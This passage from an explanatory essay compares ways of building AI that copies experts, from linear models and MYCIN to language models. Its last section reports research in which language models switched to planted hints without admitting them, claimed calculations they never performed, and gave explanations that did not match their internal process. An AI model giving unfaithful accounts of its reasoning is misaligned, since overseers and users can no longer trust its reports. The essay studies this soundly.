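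Most of these people were not experts, though. The models' average advantage was 0.11 in the 200 environments with novices and 0.01 in the 27 with experts. *C* averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. Experts and novices mostly did different tasks, so a direct comparison can mislead. But after Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for several features of the tasks, the models' advantage was still smaller for people with more expertise.

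Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at tasks that resembled real decisions and gave people no feedback while they worked. Linear models of people did better than the people themselves in 42 of 52 tasks. The models' average advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). On this evidence, an organization that replaced its experts with linear models of them could expect decisions of roughly equal quality, made faster and more cheaply.

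The higher *C* among experts might reflect intuition, or only information that the experts had and the researchers didn't give the model. Karelaia and Hogarth found that *C* averaged 0.13 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, but 0.03 when researchers supplied the values. A nurse looking at an infant has to find the cues, so experiments that present every case as a row of numbers probably underestimate what the nurse would add.

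The results also vary a lot between tasks. Forecasters of temperature and rain matched their models' accuracy to two decimal places. Clinicians who estimated patients' intelligence from their responses to inkblots beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17 in two comparisons. But five students in the same study beat their models by 0.19, so the clinicians' results are weak evidence for clinical intuition. The study had ten cues but only 30 patients, so the models may simply have fitted badly.

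### The same decisions by a different process

A formula can reproduce an expert's decisions without resembling the expert's thinking. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy for a mineral with the same chemical composition as another but a different crystal structure. Goldberg thought researchers were probably wrong to treat these formulas as explanations of how clinicians combine cues, but he saw little dispute that the formulas predicted clinicians' judgments well.

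In a 1961 experiment, a linear model of one person's judgments was more accurate than the person, even though a linear model was the wrong form for the task. Yntema and Torgerson taught people to judge the value of objects that varied in size, shape and color. The value depended on how these features combined, so the correct rule was not a weighted sum. After long practice, one participant's judgments had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct values. The linear model of that participant had a correlation of 0.89.

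Weighted sums are good at imitating other rules, as long as each cue generally points in the same direction. The linear score in the kidney example differed from the physician's threshold rule only on the pair where one patient had waited much longer. If such pairs are rare, an engineer could test the score on hundreds of past decisions and wrongly conclude that the physician adds up points.

Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), raises a further doubt about what the models copy. In Goldberg's task, formulas with random weights, constrained only so that each cue counted in the right direction, scored 0.30 on average, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. Giving every cue equal weight scored 0.34. The models' accuracy may therefore have depended mostly on which cues were included and whether each was treated as a good or bad sign,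 and little on the psychologists' sense of how much each scale mattered.

A linear model of a psychologist copies judgments that the psychologist may be unable to explain, yet anyone can read its 11 weights and see exactly how it reached a score. This complicates the argument that an AI that copies expert intuition cannot explain itself. The weights faithfully explain the model's scores but reveal little about how the psychologist thinks. That may satisfy someone who wants only consistent and inspectable decisions, but it doesn't meet the demand of Keswani and colleagues for an AI that also reasons as its user does.

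### Learning from thousands of decisions

Modern systems apply the same idea with far more data and more flexible models. In imitation learning, engineers give a neural network many examples of what experts saw and did, then adjust the network until its output matches the experts' actions. The input can be a medical record, a scan or a video. Because the network isn't limited to weighted sums, it can learn threshold rules and combinations of cues that a linear model would miss. It can therefore copy some of the knowledge that *C* measures, if the data include the relevant cues and enough examples.

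Like Goldberg's models, a network trained this way tends to lose experts' random inconsistency. One example is the transplant surgeons who turn down organs after a bad night. If the training data don't include sleep, and bad nights are unrelated to which organs become available, the network can't learn to refuse a particular kidney because the surgeon was tired. But if tired surgeons refuse more organs than rested ones, the network will learn a refusal rate that is too high overall, because errors that go in only one direction don't cancel out.

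Errors that experts share do not cancel out. One surgeon's unjustified wariness of donors with asthma may have little effect on a network trained on fifty surgeons' decisions, but if most of the fifty are wary, the network will reproduce the bias. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information and weight it wrongly, a simulation of them will do the same. Adding more surgeons' decisions wouldn't help, because those surgeons would share the misconception.

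Another problem is that records can omit the cues experts act on. Dispatch records would include the officer's order to leave the burning house, but not the heat and quiet that prompted it. A system trained on them would at best treat the order as noise, and at worst attribute it to something that happened to be in the record, such as the age of the house.

It isn't always desirable to give an AI the information that experts saw but its data lacks. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) used an algorithm to predict, from mug shots alone, which defendants judges would jail. The mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Defendants who looked well groomed, for example, were more likely to go free. A system that copied judges from court files would miss this influence. Adding the photographs would make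 it copy judges more accurately, but few people would want a court to use that version.

Imitation is also unreliable in unfamiliar situations. A network trained on house fires would have no examples to follow at the oil pumping station. The officers there knew they needed help, but a network may produce an order for an oil fire as readily as for a kitchen fire. When a task has many steps, even a small mistake can create an unfamiliar situation. A network that moves a surgical instrument slightly too far may have to continue from a position that never appears in its training data.

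SRT-H, a surgical robot that engineers at Johns Hopkins University and their colleagues described in 2025, deals with this partly by learning to correct itself. It learned from demonstrations of gallbladder surgery on pig tissue. One network processes the video and selects the next task in words, such as placing a clip, and another turns the words into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the first network can issue a correction. The team tested the robot on eight pig gallbladders not used in training. It clipped and cut the duct and artery in all eight without human help, but more slowly than a surgeon.

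This goes far beyond copying ratings on a personality test, and it suggests that imitation can transfer manual skill that surgeons would struggle to describe. But eight successes in eight attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate of around 30%, and the organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing. The robot also performed only part of an operation. Copying a surgeon's judgment about whether to operate would be a different problem, because videos of operations don't show the patients the surgeon decided not to operate on.

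### Predicting the judge or predicting the defendant

Bail decisions show why it matters whether an AI copies an expert or predicts an outcome. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied cases from New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. An engineer could train a system on the judges' decisions to estimate whether a judge would release a given defendant, or on what defendants did to estimate whether this one would miss a court date or commit a crime.

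An algorithm can learn from the judge's decision in every case, but it can learn whether release was safe only from defendants who were released. Suppose judges jail young men who seem agitated in court and release calm ones with identical criminal records, but the files don't mention agitation. An algorithm trained on the released defendants' outcomes would learn only from the calm men and might predict that all young men with such records are safe to release.

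Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because cases were assigned more or less at random. They had the algorithm pick the riskiest defendants to jail from those whom lenient judges had released, until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. These defendants had all actually gone free, so their outcomes were on record. The algorithm's choices would have prevented more crime than the stricter judges' choices did at the same jailing rate.

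In a simulation of a full policy, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Crime here includes failing to appear in court. These figures are less certain than the comparison with strict judges because they depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. Like Goldberg's models, it did better than the judges it copied, which suggests that what judges learned in the courtroom beyond the file made their predictions worse overall. In the lens model's terms, their inconsistency outweighed their extra knowledge. The algorithm trained on outcomes did even better because it could also correct mistakes that the judges made consistently.

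A judge may have aims other than preventing missed court dates, such as avoiding violence or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time, but someone had to decide to measure them. An AI that copies a judge's decisions reproduces the judge's aims without anyone having to state them. This is convenient if the aims are good, but unstated aims are hard to tell from mistakes. If judges are unusually lenient with defendants who have children, no one can tell from the record whether they think such defendants are safer or want to spare the children.

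Experts who don't see the outcomes of their decisions have had little chance to develop intuition worth copying. Yet copying is most tempting in those settings, such as Goldberg's suicide prevention center, because nobody knows the outcomes and the experts' decisions are the only data to train on. Where outcomes are available, a system can usually learn more from them than from the expert.

Outcomes can't show whether one patient's long wait should count for more than another patient's longer life. An engineer can infer a rule for such cases from a physician's past choices, including those the physician regrets, or ask the physician what the rule should be.

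## AI that copies experts' reasons

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built a medical AI by asking physicians for their rules. The program, MYCIN, recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause. It was an early expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines expert systems as AI programs designed to solve complex problems at an expert's level, to be understandable, and to take in new knowledge easily.

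### Turning interviews into rules

Most of MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules. Under one rule, bacteria from a patient's blood were probably *Bacteroides* if they were rod-shaped, Gram-negative (a result on a standard staining test) and able to live without oxygen, and had probably entered the body through the gut. The person who entered the rule rated its certainty as 9 out of 10.

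MYCIN worked backward from possible conclusions. To decide whether an infection was *Bacteroides*, it looked up the rules that led to that conclusion and checked whether the patient met their conditions, asking the physician for any missing facts. If the physician questioned the advice, MYCIN could show the rules it had used.

The order of these steps mattered little to the result. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the developers' book on MYCIN, the program could have tested the 120 organisms on its list one by one and reached the same diagnoses, though physicians would have disliked the consultation. So the program could use an expert's rules without applying them in the expert's order.

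*Knowledge Engineering*, an earlier chapter, describes how the developers collected the rules. An expert told a knowledge engineer, who translates expertise into a program, which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases to check whether the program still handled them correctly. If it didn't, they discussed what had gone wrong. Otherwise, the expert tried new cases until a problem turned up, and they started again.

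### MYCIN against the specialists

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. They gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received. The raters didn't know who had written which prescription, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

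| Prescriber | Share of ratings that were "acceptable" or better |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% |
| Resident | 45% |
| Medical student | 30% |

MYCIN's results show that written rules could produce prescriptions that experts rated about as highly as those of other experts. Its lead over the best specialist was 2 ratings out of 80, which is too small to show that the program was better.

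The experts disagreed a lot among themselves, and they rejected at least three in eight of each faculty specialist's prescriptions. In one case, MYCIN and four of the experts recommended penicillin alone. The other four rated this unacceptable because they wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN never missed a treatable infection, and neither did three of the five faculty specialists. Five of the seven failures by other prescribers involved one patient with tuberculous meningitis. The patient had experienced headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before coming to the hospital, which was a subtle clue. Unlike a physician, who has to think of the disease first, a program checks for such clues every time.

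This was only partly due to the experts' stated reasons. The developers supplemented the specialists' knowledge with published case series and hundreds of medical records. MYCIN also worked from written summaries, so someone else had already noticed and recorded the relevant symptoms.

The developers recommended this kind of system for problems where experts need time to reason and their answers "are not instantaneous." That includes choosing drugs for meningitis from a patient's file, but not sensing that a floor is about to collapse. MYCIN's success is therefore evidence that an AI can use experts' deliberation, but it gives little evidence about whether stated rules can replace their intuition. The developers had first intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978.

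### Why knowledge became the bottleneck

Getting knowledge out of experts and into the program was slow, and the developers came to see it as a bottleneck. They had already had this problem with DENDRAL, an earlier chemistry program. *Knowledge Engineering* identifies the beginning as the hardest part, when the expert has to work out how to divide up and organize what they know. The engineer knows far less about the field, and the vocabulary experts use with novices is probably too crude for solving hard problems.

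The developers had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. But experts had trouble saying how certain a conclusion was. Some wanted to see similar rules first, so they could rank a new piece of evidence above one finding and below another. Experts also sometimes needed to understand how the program would use a rule before they could write it properly.

Specific cases helped, as they did when researchers interviewed the neonatal nurses. The developers built a tool called TEIRESIAS that let experts correct MYCIN's rules while working through a case, and found that this focused the experts' attention. But the infectious disease specialists never used the whole tool routinely.

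Even a good rule left out much of what the expert knew. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's links between findings and diseases rest on a deeper understanding of disease, which is needed to justify them. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that rules of the same form can express very different kinds of knowledge. A rule might describe a cause, such as "streptomycin can cause deafness", or reflect only a coincidence at one hospital, such as a link between left-handedness and *E. coli*.

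A physician who knows why a rule holds can tell when it might fail. If MYCIN were used at another hospital, the link between streptomycin and deafness would still hold, while the link with left-handedness would probably disappear. MYCIN could accurately report using either rule, but it generally had no way to determine which would hold elsewhere.

### What people say about choosing a patient

Half a century later, people who described how they would allocate kidneys had similar trouble with numbers. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the American public, who imagined advising a hospital committee. They discussed which facts about patients should count and explained which patient they would choose in each of three pairs.

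Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear rules, so equal differences between patients didn't always count equally. One saw dependents as "more binary" because they thought the suffering was enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others cared about waiting time mainly once it reached about five years, because the researchers had told them that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

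The participants also combined the facts in different ways. Some first compared the patients on the feature they considered most important and looked at others only if the patients were close on that one. Others gave each patient points. For a few, one fact affected whether another mattered, so that dependents counted only if they were young.

Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later treated them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their choices. Some of them wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their minds.

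Most participants said that assigning weights to features matched how they decided, but they could give only relative weights, such as counting life expectancy more than obesity. When they described their strategy in general, many confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Their comments on particular pairs showed more clearly how they had decided. An engineer who asks a physician "How do you choose?" may therefore hear the reasoning the physician endorses and mistake it for a description of how the physician decides.

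The participants were lay people, and each made only three choices, which is too few to test whether they followed the rules they described. The interviews also can't reveal influences the participants didn't mention. Still, the interviews give engineers good reason to doubt that a weighted sum matches how people think about the problem, even if it predicts their choices.

### Editing the facts, then comparing

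*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani et al., 2025) presents a model that allows for such rules. In this model, a person chooses between two patients in two stages. First, the person edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". Then the person compares the edited features and picks a patient.

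In its simpler form, the model is

probability of choosing A = σ( [*h*₁(*a*₁) − *h*₁(*b*₁)] + [*h*₂(*a*₂) − *h*₂(*b*₂)] + … )

where *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, such as years waited, and *h*₁ is the rule for editing that feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. If every *h* just multiplies the feature by a fixed weight, and σ is the standard logistic curve, the model becomes logistic regression, a common statistical method. The two-stage model also allows *h* to jump at a threshold or level off. In a more complex version, one feature can change how the person edits another.

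Cousins and colleagues tested the model partly on simulated deciders, whose rules they had written themselves using the interviews. A decider called DM1 gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one point to any patient with dependents, and one point to any patient who has waited more than six years. Here is how DM1 would score an invented pair:

| | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
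|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 12 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Dependents | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Years waited | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | | 1 |

To imitate human inconsistency, DM1 then adds a random number to the difference in points, and it chooses A if the result is above zero. With a one-point lead, A gets the kidney about 84% of the time. If A had waited 5 years instead of 7, the patients would tie and each would have an even chance. If A had waited 15 years, A's chance would still be about 84%. Logistic regression can't represent this pattern, because it counts every additional year of waiting equally.

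The two-stage model recovered both thresholds from 1,000 of DM1's choices: the jumps between no dependents and one, and after six years of waiting. These rules were not easy to see in the logistic regression or in the decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions.

Although the two-stage model was designed around people's heuristics, it can't exactly reproduce DM1's very simple rule about years of life. Suppose three patients would gain 5, 10 and 15 years. DM1 gives the patient with more years a one-point lead in every pair. In the formula above, the lead of 15 years over 5 must equal the lead of 15 over 10 plus the lead of 10 over 5. If those two leads are one point each, the lead of 15 over 5 must be two points, not one.

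### What equal accuracy leaves open

Cousins and colleagues also fitted models to the choices of real people, 15 in one study and 40 in another. They used 70% of each person's choices to fit the model and the rest to test it. The table shows the average share of choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
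| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For real people, the two-stage model and logistic regression were almost equally accurate. We therefore can't tell from their accuracy whether people were using thresholds or adding up weighted features, since both processes could lead to nearly all the same choices. The tree's lower scores don't answer this question either. A tree can represent thresholds easily, but it needs many branches to approximate a weighted sum.

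The true decision rules were known only for the simulated deciders. The two-stage model had an advantage on these deciders, but Cousins and colleagues had given them the kinds of rules the model was meant to find. The test shows that the model can detect such rules when they exist, but it doesn't show that real people follow them.

According to the fitted model, one participant in Study One cared about additional years of life only when a patient had no dependents, and saw a much bigger difference between zero and one dependent than between one and two. This resembles the reasoning some people gave in the interviews. But the model predicted 78% of the participant's choices and logistic regression predicted 76%, so the choices are only weak evidence for the fitted model over logistic regression.

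An engineer could learn more by testing the participant on pairs where the two models disagree, such as a patient with one dependent and a patient with four. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest changing the features that people say matter and checking whether their choices change as their stated reasoning implies. They would combine this with other evidence, such as what people say while thinking aloud.

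For the two-stage model, the researchers used what people said in interviews only to help decide what kinds of rules to allow. Each person's choices then determined the details. This seems wise because, in experiments by Morris and colleagues on homes and movies, people described fairly accurately how much weight they gave each factor but often misdescribed how they combined the factors. An engineer who hard-coded a physician's description of the whole procedure would be relying on the physician's account of how the factors combine, which is the part more likely to be wrong.

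### The cost in accuracy

Some critics of cognitive alignment argue that an AI confined to human ways of reasoning can never match the accuracy of other AIs. Keswani and colleagues reply that there is no principled reason to expect lower accuracy, and that early results, including those on kidneys, don't always show it. In the two kidney studies, a neural network, which can fit unusual patterns far more freely, predicted 89% and 86% of choices, slightly less than the two-stage model. Restricting a model can improve its accuracy if the restriction keeps it from mistaking random variation for a pattern.

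But these results only show how well an AI predicts a person's choices, not how well it would predict how long a kidney will last or whether a defendant will return to court. On those questions, how much accuracy an AI loses by reasoning like an expert depends on how well the expert reasons. In Goldberg's data on psychiatric patients, the best linear formula was much more accurate than the typical model of a psychologist. An AI that had to weigh the test scores as the psychologist did would lose that advantage, even if it copied the psychologist perfectly.

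Another objection is that no single person makes enough decisions to train an AI that reasons like them. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and using people's explanations to reduce the number of decisions needed. In principle, a physician who says that waiting time matters only after six years could save an engineer from collecting hundreds of examples. But if the physician is wrong, the AI will start with a false rule, and the engineer will need more of the physician's decisions to discover the mistake.

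### Giving a language model the reasons

Engineers once had to turn an interview with an expert into hundreds of formal rules. With a language model, they can put the expert's reasons in the prompt or train the model on physicians' written explanations. They can also ask physicians for a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and reward the model for meeting it. Or they can reward the model for each good step, such as asking about recent surgery before deciding that a red, swollen leg is infected.

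These methods can make a model better at medicine without making it reason like a physician. Suppose a physician recognizes a blood clot immediately, then writes a careful comparison of three diagnoses for the training data. A model trained on this text learns the comparison, which may be excellent but isn't how the physician reached the diagnosis. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers have trained models on intermediate reasoning steps mainly to make them better at complex tasks. A model's written steps also may not describe its own computation.

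In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a description of a decision maker is enough to steer a language model. They invented three people who differed in how much risk they would accept when choosing a health insurance plan. For each choice, they prompted GPT-4 or GPT-5 five times with a description of the person it should imitate and five times with descriptions of the other two, then combined the answers.

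Prompted with a description, the language models matched the invented people's choices about as well as an older kind of AI that looks up similar past cases, though the older system did slightly better for the person with a moderate tolerance for risk. The test was simple because the three people differed in only one trait and a formula supplied the "correct" choices. A real physician's reasons are harder to summarize, and the physician may not follow them consistently.

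A language model may be more useful for drawing out a person's reasons than for imitating them from a short description. *CogInstrument* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a conversation into a diagram of the user's beliefs, preferences and limits, with arrows showing how they depend on each other. For example, someone may prefer cheap hotels but be willing to pay more for verified reviews. A list would show these as two separate preferences, without showing that the second overrides the first.

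CogInstrument prompts the user about connections that seem uncertain, and the user can correct the diagram. In a study with 12 people, it made it easier for them to inspect and revise their reasoning than an ordinary chatbot did, and increased their trust in the system. But the tasks involved planning rather than expert judgment, and a person may sincerely approve a diagram that doesn't show how they decide. The system does some of the translation that a knowledge engineer would do, but an expert still has to know, or discover, what belongs in the diagram.

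### When reasons and choices conflict

Engineers can't always make an AI follow both what people say and what they do. For the hiring manager who values a range of educational backgrounds but favors graduates of elite universities, an AI trained on the manager's choices would pick different candidates from one that followed their stated reasons.

Keswani and colleagues want the AI to follow the reasoning that the manager endorses. They suggest that the system raise the conflict in private and ask why it exists. The manager might discover a bias and tell the system to avoid it. Users could also flag habits that appear only when they are tired or stressed. This is better than automatically trusting the manager's choices, because people may regret some of their past behavior.

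If the manager rejects the preference for elite universities, the AI also stops copying the way the manager actually chose. The manager's track record came from those past choices, so it is no longer evidence that the AI will choose well.

Cousins and colleagues raise the same issue about their own model. It assumes, for instance, that the order in which a person sees two patients doesn't affect the choice. People sometimes violate such assumptions, and most would probably call that a mistake. Cousins and colleagues accept that the model may therefore represent an idealized version of a person's reasoning rather than their actual process, and leave the question for future research.

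The reasons people endorse can also change. The participant who began to care about working hours had earlier said, sincerely, that they shouldn't matter. Neither opinion is obviously the true one, though the later one came after more thought. An engineer who asks for reasons only once may build in a view that the expert would abandon after seeing a few difficult cases. Asking again after the expert has seen what the AI would do should help, but the expert may still change their mind later.

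The most serious problem is that experts may reject something valuable because they can't explain it. Suppose some of the manager's favorite candidates from elite universities also wrote unusually clear answers on their applications, and the manager was responding to the writing without realizing it. The choices would look like snobbery, perhaps even to the manager. Removing the preference for elite universities could then remove a useful sign of ability along with an unfair advantage.

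The neonatal nurses show that this risk isn't only theoretical. If engineers had asked the nurses for the reasoning they endorsed before interviewers drew out the cues they actually used, the nurses might well have given the textbook's list. An AI that followed that list would have been easy to explain but could have missed infants the nurses would have caught.

Once interviewers had identified the cues, nurses could decide whether to endorse them. Engineers should therefore look for what experts respond to before asking what the AI should follow. Where outcomes are available, engineers can also test an unexplained cue by checking whether predictions get worse without it. The hiring manager's records would allow only a partial test because, like bail records, they lack outcomes for people turned down.

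No outcome can settle how to weigh a long wait for a kidney against a longer life. On questions like this, an AI has much stronger reason to follow a physician's considered view than habits the physician would reject. But predictions of how long a kidney will last can be checked against outcomes. If a physician's unexplained hunches about donors improve those predictions, the physician's inability to defend them is a poor reason to discard them.

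## Whether an AI's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used

A language model that learns from physicians' written explanations will probably learn to write good ones. It might read about a patient with a red, swollen leg, spend two paragraphs comparing an infection with a blood clot, and settle on the clot. The comparison may have produced that answer. Or the model may have matched the case to a clot at once, as an experienced physician might, and then written the kind of text that usually precedes such an answer. In that case, it fails the second half of premise 4, the demand for truthful reporting, even if the patient does have a clot.

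### Faithful, plausible and correct

A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the decision. An explanation can be medically correct and plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, without being faithful. Suppose a model diagnosed a blood clot only because the referring doctor had suggested one, but explained the diagnosis by citing the patient's recent surgery. Surgery does raise the risk of clots, so the explanation is plausible and medically correct, but it is unfaithful. An explanation that cited the referring doctor's suggestion would have been faithful but useless to a physician who wanted an independent opinion.

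Training a model on physicians' explanations or rubrics improves the qualities a physician can judge by reading, but it doesn't check how the model reached its answer. Keswani and colleagues argue that nobody can honestly promise truthful explanations unless someone can verify which process the system used.

Checking whether the stated reasoning produced the answer is easy with MYCIN's rules or a linear formula. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a way to make a language model's reasoning similarly easy to check. The model translates a question into computer code, and running the code produces the answer. This doesn't work for open-ended problems that nobody can translate into code, which probably include most of what a physician considers at a bedside.

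For those problems, the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, is the closest thing to a record of its reasoning. The model can use this text as it continues, so a chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than like the physician's explanation the next morning. But the model also computes a lot between words, and none of that computation appears in the text.

### Planting a hint

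Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the main test of faithfulness in 2023. They slipped biasing details into prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favored, and found that these details changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Researchers now usually run the test like this:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
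3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the AI's stated reasoning mentions the influence. Nisbett and Bellows used much the same logic when they varied details in a job applicant's file and asked readers what had swayed them.

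Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged the hints it used only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Young ran a larger version of the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size made little difference, and two models with the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 32 billion, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

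The table shows the results for the five text hints. Young had another AI model judge whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. For comparison, he also searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three AI judges.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced cases | Faithful, single judge | Faithful, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
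| A Stanford professor believed it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata listed it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any mention of the opinion as faithful, while the single judge also required the reasoning to show that the answer depended on it. Models seem to have often mentioned the opinion and then argued for the answer as if it hadn't mattered. A medical AI could do the same with a referring doctor's diagnosis.

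These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, and Young thinks the reasons include more explicit hints and a more generous judge. Models may also have switched some answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, since a model can answer the same hard question differently each time. This would most distort the figure for the model's own earlier answer, which is based on very few cases. But even at the higher overall figure, models did not acknowledge the hint in about one in six of the answers it influenced.

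Users may see even less, because many products show only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a 2026 study, used keywords to sort 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model's answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't in 55.4% of cases, and both mentioned it in 32.4%. Young found a similar gap in his data and calls it "suppression", but his prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, and a brief reply leaves little room for reasons. Either way, a physician who reads only the final answer could miss an influence that the model had written down.

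Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought can help people catch bad behavior even if it doesn't describe the whole computation. If a model wrongly writes that a patient has had no recent surgery, a physician can see the mistake whether or not the rest of the text is faithful.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

The hint test shows that an explanation left something out, but not what the model did instead. To find that out, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network out of "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how the features affected each other.

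When the model adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The model has in effect memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, and it does give 95, so the explanation is plausible. But the researchers found the same two paths active in this conversation, and no sign of the school method.

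They also checked that the last-digit path affects what the model writes. The same feature is active when the model works out the year in a journal citation by adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add by getting answers right, which didn't require its method to match its explanation. The same could happen to a model that learns diagnosis from outcomes but learns to explain it from textbooks.

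In this example the model gave its explanation after the answer. Writing the steps first can help, but the written steps don't always match the ones the model used. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model wrote out its steps for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead there.

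The method captures only part of what the model computes, so a calculation may have taken place even if the method finds no trace of it. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Like the shoppers Nisbett and Wilson questioned, the model seems to have explained itself using a common theory of how people think, not by observing its own process. When people use that theory to explain themselves, it is often right because it describes people. Someone who says they carried the 1 probably did. A language model applies the same theory to a process that may be nothing like a person's, so its explanation can be false even if it would be true of most people.

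However, a model's stated reasoning is much easier to check than a person's. A person who has read one version of an applicant's file can't judge a second version as if they hadn't seen the first. Researchers can give a model the same question with and without a hint, and it answers each version with no memory of the other. They can also change something inside the model and see whether its answer changes.

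One experiment is relevant to the idea that an AI that decides by recognition can't explain itself. Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, and pain in the upper right of the abdomen, then asked which one other symptom to ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Nobody had mentioned preeclampsia, and the model hadn't written any reasoning, but its internal features representing the condition were already active. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis it had represented.

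The model went straight from a few cues to a diagnosis, which looks a lot like recognition. But the researchers could see which cues counted and roughly how much, which nobody can do with a nurse. The explanation the model wrote afterward also named preeclampsia, so it was faithful on this point.

One case was simple, with textbook symptoms. In another, a man had been short of breath for a month and had swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and neatly explained how the answer would change the diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had actually compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

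### Models that report their own weights

The best evidence that models can describe their own decisions comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The experiment resembles coauthor Adam Morris's study of how people choose homes and movies. Researchers have to estimate what a person cares about, but in this experiment they could decide in advance what the model would care about.

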